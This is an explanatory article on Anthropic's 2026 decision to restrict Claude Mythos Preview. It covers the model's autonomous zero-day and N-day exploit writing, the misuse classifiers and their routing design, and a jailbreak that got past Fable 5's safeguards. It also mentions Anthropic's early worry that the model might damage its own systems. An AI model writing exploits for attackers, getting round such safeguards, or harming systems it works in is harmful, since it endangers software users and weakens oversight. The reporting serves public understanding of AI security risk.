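# Anthropic's April 2026 decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release

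## What Anthropic announced in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it offered the model to a limited set of organisations so they could use it to find and fix security flaws in important software.

Anthropic makes the Claude family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, reason through problems, and write and run computer code. Before Mythos Preview, the company sold these models in three sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from the smallest and cheapest to the largest. Its strongest model on the market in early April was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Mythos Preview was also a general-purpose model, but more capable. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026),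 attributes the new model's skill at security work to its general strength in coding and reasoning. That skill is as useful to an intruder as to a defender, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the decision to withhold the model from general release was "largely due to" these capabilities.

### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the software should prevent. One of Anthropic's examples was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's aim. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks, and researchers find many flaws that nobody ever writes an exploit for.

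A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers, so no patch (a correction to the code) exists for it. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that some systems still have, usually because their owners have not installed the patch. The N stands for the number of days since the flaw became public. Security researchers call a skill dual use when it serves both defence and attack. For example, an attacker could find a flaw using the same search that a maintainer would use to find and fix it.

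Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, a document that reports the model's capabilities and safety tests. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available commercially.

Developers can let a model out in several ways, and much of the confusion about the April decision comes from running them together:

- General availability: any customer who accepts the usual terms can use the model through an app or through a programming interface (API), by which the customer's own software sends requests to the model.
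- Limited release: only organisations that the developer chooses can use the model, for agreed purposes, while the developer keeps hosting it.
- Staged release: the developer opens up a model, or its larger versions, step by step, with time between steps to study the effects.
- Publishing the weights: the developer lets anyone download the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model. People who download them can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot call the copies back.

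Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release. It kept the model's weights private, as it does with its other Claude models, and lists controls against weight theft among its precautions.

### From training to the announcement

According to Anthropic, early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. The company's first worry was that the model might damage Anthropic's own systems while working in them. To gain some assurance that it would not, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend, before letting staff use an early version widely. It had never done this before an internal launch. The review went well enough for Anthropic to open the first early version to staff on 24 February 2026.

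The later decision about outside access rested on a different concern. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic says it limited access to a small group of partners because of those findings. Its account of the release decision doesn't say when it made that choice, but a leak shows that restricted access had at least been put in writing by late March.

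Nolan (2026) broke the news of the model in Fortune on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic's content management system, the software behind its public blog, made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting, which left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who searched for them, including a draft blog post announcing the model. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had separately found and reviewed the files. After Fortune told Anthropic of the leak, the company closed public access to the files, blamed "human error", and called them early drafts of content considered for publication. It also confirmed that the model existed and that a small group of early access customers was testing it.

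In the draft, Anthropic planned to start with early access for organisations, so that they could begin strengthening their code before other models of similar ability arrived. The draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) adds, from copies of the draft that had allegedly surfaced online, that Anthropic planned to widen access through the Claude API gradually and was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The copies came in two versions, nearly identical except that the model was called Mythos in one and Capybara in the other.

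The plan in the draft differs from the decision of 7 April. The March text described a staged release ending in some kind of general release, with cost as one of the obstacles. In April Anthropic announced a limited release of this model with no later stage, and held out the prospect of general availability only for other models of the same class. It no longer gave cost as a reason and spoke of safeguards instead. The significance of the change is hard to judge, because an unfinished draft is weak evidence of a settled plan, and the leaked text cannot show when Anthropic changed its mind, or whether it did. But the draft does show that less than two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had put in writing a commercial reason for delay as well as a security one.

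Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the limited release on 7 April. The company had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US government officials. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year.

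### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing, after a butterfly with transparent wings. The announcement lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The other eleven were three big cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four makers of chips, devices or network equipment (NVIDIA, Broadcom, Apple and Cisco), the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure, so they could scan their own systems and open-source code. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply for access through a separate programme.

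The terms restricted use to defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic expected partners to look for vulnerabilities in their own code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure devices on their networks, and carry out penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The company's ordinary usage policy also applied. Anthropic monitored the traffic for signs of misuse but did not block requests automatically, because a trusted defender may have good reason to ask for an exploit.

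Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the first phase, which it called a research preview. Split evenly among the more than fifty organisations, that would be a little under $2 million each. Afterwards, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Participants could use the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on any fixes it could disclose.

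### What Anthropic withheld, and for how long

Ordinary customers, whether individuals or companies, could not use Mythos Preview. The partners could use it only for security work, although it was also Anthropic's best model for programming, research assistance and office work. Anthropic itself used the model extensively in its day-to-day work, including AI research, according to the system card. The company was more open with information about the model, publishing a system card of more than 240 pages and, alongside it, a technical post that described some of the vulnerabilities developers had already patched.

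Anthropic wrote in the announcement, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". This was a statement of intention about one named model, with no end date. The same sentence gave the company's "eventual goal" of letting its users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", for security and many other uses. Mythos-class is Anthropic's name for models with capabilities at the level of Mythos Preview. Reaching the goal required progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. It set no date for reaching the goal.

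Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards that pass requests on cybersecurity and some other subjects to a weaker model. On the same day it launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, for Glasswing partners only. It later suspended access to both models, then restored it. Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview's users an upgrade to Mythos 5 and marked the old model as deprecated, which Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines as still working but no longer recommended. As of late November 2026, the company had not announced a retirement date for it.

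In practice, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview permanently, but it withheld most of what a Mythos-class model can do for 63 days. The strongest security capabilities are still restricted to vetted users, though the vetting process is now wider. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries and offers the latest Mythos model only to organisations that pass its checks. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply.

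### "Too dangerous to release"

Journalists have often described the April decision more bluntly. The photo caption in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) states that Anthropic "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". 9to5Google's *Claude Mythos goes public in new Fable 5 model* uses the phrase "too dangerous for public availability".

Anthropic used the word "release" inconsistently in the model's system card. It writes in one passage that it decided to release the model to a small number of partners, but in a footnote a few pages later that the model "has not been released". The caption matches the footnote, but readers could take it to mean that nobody outside Anthropic could use the model, when more than fifty organisations could. 9to5Google's wording does not give that impression.

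Calling the model "dangerous" is partly fair. Anthropic wrote that the fallout could be severe if such capabilities spread to people not committed to using them safely. The danger it described was mainly in computer security and came from open access without adequate safeguards. Anthropic judged the model's overall catastrophic risk to be low and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules by which it limits such risks, did not require the decision to withhold the model. It expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to remain low even under general availability, though with substantial uncertainty.

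The short version also omits the second half of Anthropic's sentence. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was too risky to open to every customer with the safeguards it had then, and it intended to offer similarly capable models widely once it had better safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) comes closer to this because it ties the restriction to insufficient safeguards, although the "handful of organizations" it mentions already numbered more than fifty on the first day.

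## What the model could do, and how well the claims were checked

Anthropic said Mythos Preview's big improvement was in writing exploits rather than finding vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated high-severity. But Opus 4.6 could rarely turn a flaw into a working attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post Anthropic published with the announcement, puts Opus 4.6's success rate at writing exploits unaided close to zero.

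They write that Mythos Preview was "in a different league". Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete one by the next morning. This is an anecdote, with no count of failed attempts. The tests below give better evidence.

### The Firefox test

Anthropic's cleanest comparison tested only the ability to write exploits. Anthropic gave each model flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147, in the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, and asked it to write exploits for them. Mozilla had fixed all the flaws in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, and in another 29 attempts it gained some control over the program without completing the attack.

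Carlini and colleagues don't say how many attempts produced the 181 full exploits. Anthropic's system card describes 250 trials, and *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile critique from flyingpenguin, cites success rates from the card of 72.4% for full exploits and 84.0% with partial successes included. Those rates exactly match 181 full exploits and 29 partial successes in 250 trials. So the 181 almost certainly came from those trials, and the success rate was about 72%, against 1% or less for Opus 4.6.

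The 72% is a share of attempts, though, and most of the successful ones used the same two bugs. Mythos Preview could exploit a couple of bugs very reliably, but that is little evidence of how many of Firefox's bugs it could exploit. The test setup also left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker targeting a real Firefox user would have had to get past those too.

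flyingpenguin calls the result a "sorry disappointment" for these reasons. I​t is a weaker result than 181 exploits sounds, but the criticism goes too far, because Opus 4.6 worked on the same set of flaws, with the same defences missing, and nearly always failed.

### Other measurements

A broader test gave similar results. Anthropic ran its models on about a thousand code repositories covered by OSS-Fuzz, a project that continuously tests open-source software for crashes. It ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, and graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, a complete takeover of the program. Opus 4.6 caused around 250 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none above. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten full takeovers, each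 of a different, fully patched program.

The new model did a little more than twice as well as the old one at the bottom of the scale, but at the top the difference was one of kind, as Anthropic claimed. Ten takeovers in about 7,000 runs is only about one in 700, but an attacker can tolerate many failures if each run costs little.

Standard benchmarks had become less useful. Mythos Preview solved every puzzle in Cybench, a set drawn from hacking competitions, so the test could no longer measure improvement. It scored 0.83 on CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. The gain was clear but much smaller than in the exploit tests, which is consistent with the model's advantage being mainly in exploitation.

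Old flaws pose another problem for testing, because a model may have read about them in training. Carlini and colleagues noticed Mythos Preview referring to published walkthroughs in a few cases. They therefore relied mostly on zero-days, which the model can't have memorised. They gave it a program's source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy check the reports.

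About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the total is the fairer price. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000. The findings included a 16-year-old flaw that human reviewers and automated testing had missed.

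The most serious example Anthropic could discuss in April was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. After several hours of scanning, the model found the flaw and wrote an exploit for it, with no human help beyond the initial request. The exploit let anyone on the internet take full control of an affected server without a password.

Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on N-days, or known flaws, in Linux. From a list of 100, the model picked 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for those succeeded. In one case the whole process took under a day and cost under $2,000. These exploits let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it, but they don't show that the model could break in from outside.

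### Failures and the UK test

Anthropic disclosed several failures in the same post. The model found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layers of defences kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not produce a working exploit for that either. The FFmpeg flaw wasn't critical, and the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit.

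People also helped produce some of the most alarming results. Carlini and colleagues report that the model attacked several web browsers on its own, but that researchers then worked with it to make those attacks more severe. One result was a web page that gave an attacker access to the core of a visitor's operating system. The browser makers had not yet patched the flaws, so Anthropic gave no details that outsiders could check.

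The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, ran its own test in April. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The result is valuable because it came from outside Anthropic, and because a long attack requires the model to keep going after each success, which tests on single flaws don't measure. But with only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulation also doesn't show how the model would perform against a real organisation whose staff were trying to stop it.

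### "Thousands" of serious flaws

In the April announcement, Anthropic said it had used the model to find "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical. Outsiders could check very little of this, because developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers.

Anthropic's evidence was a sample of the model's reports. It hired security contractors to review reports by hand before sending them to developers, and by April they had reviewed 198. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of these and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic reasoned that if the same held for the remaining findings, it had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity, though it acknowledged that it couldn't be certain.

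A random sample of 198 would be big enough to give a decent estimate, but this one probably wasn't random, since Anthropic sent the reviewers the findings it considered most severe first. Agreement about severity also doesn't show how many reports were false alarms. An automatic tool can confirm that a crash is real for the memory errors that made up most of Anthropic's examples, but no such tool exists for flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in.

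A larger sample followed in May, by which time Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these. According to Anthropic's results, quoted by longform.social, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and high or critical. Anthropic credited the assessments to six independent security firms, but Help Net Security, in *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*, says Anthropic did some of them itself.

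The May figures make the April sample look too favourable. Reviewers confirmed the high or critical rating for only 69% of the flaws that turned out to be real, so exact agreement on severity in this group could not have exceeded 69%. If 62.4% of all 6,202 high or critical ratings held up, Anthropic would still have nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software alone. That would support the claim of "thousands", although more than a third of the model's own ratings would not have held up.

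Anthropic (2026) later reported much closer agreement on its disclosure dashboard, a public page that tracks these findings. As of 2 November, outside firms agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating on 88.0% of 1,868 findings. But this figure covers only flaws that Anthropic had reported, or was due to report, to developers. Because Anthropic prioritises serious flaws for reporting, many of the findings that reviewers downgraded may have been left out. Even within this group, the firms upheld only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings, and rated most of the other flaws "high".

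In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, Garrity (2026) examined the published list of findings about five months after the announcement. Among findings that both Claude and the developers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, compared with only 51.3% for the developers. Part of the gap arises because projects have their own severity rules, which Claude did not have when it rated the flaws. Developers also know better than an outside reviewer whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

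The developers of curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet, had a worse experience. Garrity says that three of the five findings Mythos Preview gave them were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to overturn a 90% rate based on more than a thousand, but they show that the rate can vary a lot between projects.

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 as real. This is good evidence that Anthropic's models found thousands of real flaws, although the total covers all Claude models and, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), includes duplicates and bugs that developers don't intend to fix. The evidence for thousands of serious flaws is weaker. Of the 1,868 findings for which Anthropic published both ratings, the firms rated 1,411 high or critical. Any higher count of serious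 flaws in open-source software still depends largely on extrapolation.

### The published hashes

Anthropic knew that readers couldn't check claims about secret flaws, so its April post included fifteen hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Anyone who has the file can compute the hash again, but in practice nobody can recover the file from its hash or make a second file with the same hash.

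When Anthropic publishes one of the files, readers can confirm that it has not changed since the hash appeared. Until then, the hash proves almost nothing about what Anthropic found, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of flaws, but the fifteen hashes cover fewer than fifteen, because some flaws have one hash for a report and another for an exploit.

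Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's developer. For flaws it had reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. A 17 July copy of the post still showed hashes without links, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic has released the documents since.

Anthropic has published details of many other findings, and some may be the unnamed flaws from its April post. For example, the dashboard now lists a flaw in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, that resembles the virtual machine flaw in that post. The similarity suggests that they are the same flaw, but only the matching file would confirm it.

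Anthropic has also started a bigger list of hashes, with 7,349 entries by November. Once the waiting period for a flaw ends, readers can download the underlying document and check it against the hash, which is an improvement on April. The dates on the list are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash.

### What partners and developers reported

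On 22 May Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Much of that total cannot be checked by outsiders, and the severity ratings deserve the same caution as those for open-source software.

Firefox 150 included protections for 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had identified with Mythos Preview, according to a Wired report quoted by the weblog ldstephens. That is about twelve times the 22 that Opus 4.6 found in its two weeks on Firefox. The comparison is loose, since the two searches may have differed in length and effort, but the 271 figure comes from Mozilla, which had to fix the flaws.

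Fixes arrived slowly. According to dashboard figures quoted in a post on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source developers by 22 May, and they had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and developers had patched 629, or about 12%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low share of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

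A low patch rate is poor evidence that the flaws aren't real, since volunteers maintain many open-source projects and someone has to review each report. The complaint about the data is stronger. Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in the detailed list when the dashboard's headline figure was 421. Garrity also found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of flaws reported to developers, after finding that many reports were duplicates.

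### Could public models do the same?

Some critics doubted that Mythos Preview was special. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This fairly challenges the idea that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, and Anthropic itself had written that Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere it looked.

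Finding a published flaw again is easier than discovering it, however, because the tester already knows that the program has a flaw and roughly what kind. A weaker model might recognise the flaw when pointed to it but miss it when searching a whole operating system. A full replication would have to start from the same point as Anthropic's runs and count the false alarms.

An independent research company showed that Opus 4.6 could exploit the FreeBSD flaw too. According to Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 needed human guidance to do this, while Mythos Preview did not.

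In May, academic researchers published two harder exploit benchmarks that allowed better comparisons. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench gives each model the same 41 patched flaws in the engine that runs web page code in Chrome, and a program scores the exploits. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of the flaws. No other model did so with any of them under the same conditions, though a model using its own proprietary tools did so with two. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, and ExploitBench's creators then verified the results and transcripts.

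ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, with 898 known flaws and a limit of two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, about 17%, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The standard version switches off security defences, so the 17% overstates what the model would achieve against well-protected systems. The comparison between the two models is more reliable, since both were tested on the same flaws under the same rules.

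## Anthropic's reasons for withholding the model, and how they held up

Anthropic's case for the limited release appears in pieces across the announcement, the system card and the technical post. Put together, it rests on four premises:

1. The skills that let Mythos Preview fix flaws also let it exploit them, and people without security training can use those skills.
2. Attackers could gain more than defenders in the short term, because patching is slow.
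3. Cyber safeguards, the classifiers and access rules that detect or block harmful security requests, were not yet good enough for general release.
4. A limited release would give defenders a head start before models of similar ability spread.

Anthropic's case for withholding the model depended on all four claims. If its safeguards had been good enough, it could have opened the model to everyone and blocked the dangerous requests. Restricting one model would have given defenders very little extra time if rivals had been close behind. Events after April tested the claims about safeguards and the head start much harder than the other two.

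### Skills that serve both sides

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security work, and that the model got better at both patching and exploiting flaws as it improved in general. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly thinks attack skills across the field increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress.

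If that is right, a developer can't easily remove the harmful uses of the skill and keep the useful ones. While training its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tried to reduce the model's security skills more than its other skills. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.7 passed 48.6% of expert-level security tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. But Opus 4.7 was the weaker model overall, so the gap doesn't show that the experiment worked.

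The claim about untrained users rests mainly on Anthropic's story of engineers who asked for an exploit and had one by morning. The claim matters because, as Anthropic argues, many flaws had survived for years only for lack of people with the expertise to find and exploit them. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well but needed more scaffolding, the instructions and tools that a person builds around a model. Skilled attackers can build that scaffolding themselves, so a model that needs little of it would help unskilled attackers most.

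But if attackers and defenders need the same skill, withholding the model from attackers also withholds it from defenders who are not partners. Anthropic more or less concedes this. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced security tools. Even with the partners it added that day, Anthropic was reaching perhaps one in a thousand of them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

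Anthropic replies that it chose partners whose software many others depend on. When a partner fixes a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people each. These fixes don't help with software that an organisation wrote for itself, for which Anthropic recommended its public models. It later released Claude Security, a scanning and patching product built on the publicly available Opus 4.8. CyberScoop reports that users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with it in three weeks. Outsiders therefore had decent tools, though not the best ones. General release would have helped them more only if they had put the model to use faster than attackers did.

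### Why attackers might gain first

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, based on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. When fuzzers became widely used, some people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but fuzzing also became a standard way to protect open-source software. The researchers think language models will follow the same path, with developers eventually fixing bugs before new code ships. The comparison is a fair reason for long-term optimism, but it doesn't show how long the dangerous period will last.

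The short-term worry comes from defence taking much more work than attack. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write and test a patch, and get everyone to install it. By June Anthropic was calling verifying, disclosing and patching flaws the bottleneck in security, and the low patch rate for the flaws it had reported supported this. CyberScoop cites a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

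Slow patching is also a problem for Project Glasswing, because a published patch lets attackers compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. The best evidence for this objection comes from Anthropic's N-day tests on Linux, in which Mythos Preview wrote working exploits unaided, given only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it. Carlini and colleagues say this had historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. A programme that produces thousands of patches therefore also gives attackers clues to thousands of flaws, and an organisation that is slow to update may be in more danger after a patch than before it.

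ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* raises the related concern that the growing store of unpatched flaws could itself become a target. Anthropic requires new partners to meet its security requirements before they get access, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Leaving the flaws unfixed would not be safer, since attackers with similar models would find them anyway. Anthropic's answer is to get fixes released and installed faster. Carlini and colleagues advise software users to turn on automatic updates and treat security fixes as urgent, and distributors to ship most fixes without waiting for the next scheduled release. Withholding Mythos Preview also helps, because attackers without it had to use weaker tools to turn patches into exploits. But that protection ends when they get a comparable model, and many systems may still be unpatched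 by then. The objection strengthens the premise that patching is slow, but it makes a short head start look less valuable.

### The missing safeguards

In April, Anthropic used probes to spot misuse of Mythos Preview. Probes are small classifiers that read signals from inside the model while it works. Anthropic sorted what the probes were meant to detect into three categories.

| Category | How Anthropic saw it | Example | Plan for general-release models |
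|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Benign use is very rare | Writing a computer worm, which spreads itself between machines | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Some use is benign, but attacks could do significant harm | Writing exploits | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Benign use is frequent, with some potential for harm | Finding vulnerabilities | No block announced |

Anthropic did not block the middle category for its partners, because that would have denied them exploit writing, the skill in which the model had improved most. Instead, it relied on vetting the partners and monitored their use. In a general release, users would not have been vetted, so Anthropic would have had to rely on the classifiers to prevent misuse.

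That suggests Anthropic could instead have released the model to everyone in April with the first two categories blocked. OpenAI took a similar two-tier approach, selling GPT-5.5 generally and vetting security researchers and organisations for access to its more capable security models. Anthropic's reply was that it planned to test the new safeguards on a less risky Opus model first.

The trial began on 16 April, nine days after the Mythos announcement, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 (Quartz, 2026). The model had safeguards that automatically blocked requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk security uses. Anthropic also opened a Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals could apply to use the model for legitimate work such as penetration testing.

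On 2 June, Anthropic still said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" them. One week later, it launched Fable 5 and said the model's safeguards were robust enough for general release.

The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the design of Fable 5 partly explains the difference. Anthropic had written on 2 June that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. With Fable 5 it largely gave up on precision. When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. The same applies to most requests about biology and chemistry, and to suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a competitor on its answers. Anthropic's Dianne Penn explained, in a report carried by the security news site teiss, that even a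 student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in a software package gets an answer from Opus 4.8. In April that request would have fallen into the mildest category, for which Anthropic had announced no block.

The title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is therefore accurate. Only Glasswing partners got the cyber capabilities, through Mythos 5, which is the same model without the cyber safeguards.

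Anthropic might have been able to do this in April, since passing risky requests to a weaker model was a simple idea and the company had been running classifiers on its models for some time. It reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. If usage had been similar in April, most customers could have had a Mythos-class model two months earlier and rarely been switched to the weaker one.

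The harder part was resisting jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get around a safeguard. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards in the month before launch. An outside bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. These results make it believable that the extra two months mattered, but they don't show how well cruder safeguards would have worked in April. Anthropic's third premise holds for the safeguards it wanted but is less convincing for the blunt ones it finally used.

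### The suspension of Fable 5

The safeguards were first tested publicly within three days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the Department of Commerce gave the order on national security grounds.

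The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

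Anthropic attributed the bypass to how it sets its classifiers. They block requests that are clearly harmful or ambiguous, as well as some that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets past the block on requests in that margin but unlocks nothing dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor and, in a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, disagreed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling the model.

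This is the company's own account, and it had a strong incentive to play down the bypass. The comparison with weaker models is still a strong point if the tests were fair, because a bypass that gives users nothing new does little harm. Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

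The episode gives some support to Anthropic's caution in April. If outsiders could get around the safeguards so soon, even after two more months of work, earlier safeguards would probably have done no better. The episode also shows that a general release carried a political risk that Anthropic hadn't included in its April argument.

Anthropic has since relied on vetting for the strongest security uses. Its Cyber Verification Program at first covered only Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded the program into three access tiers. All three include Claude Mythos 5.1 and block less than the public models do, and existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. This partly answers the complaint about outsiders, who can now apply for access instead of waiting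 for an invitation.

### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. A week later AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed its 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that anyone could already use GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

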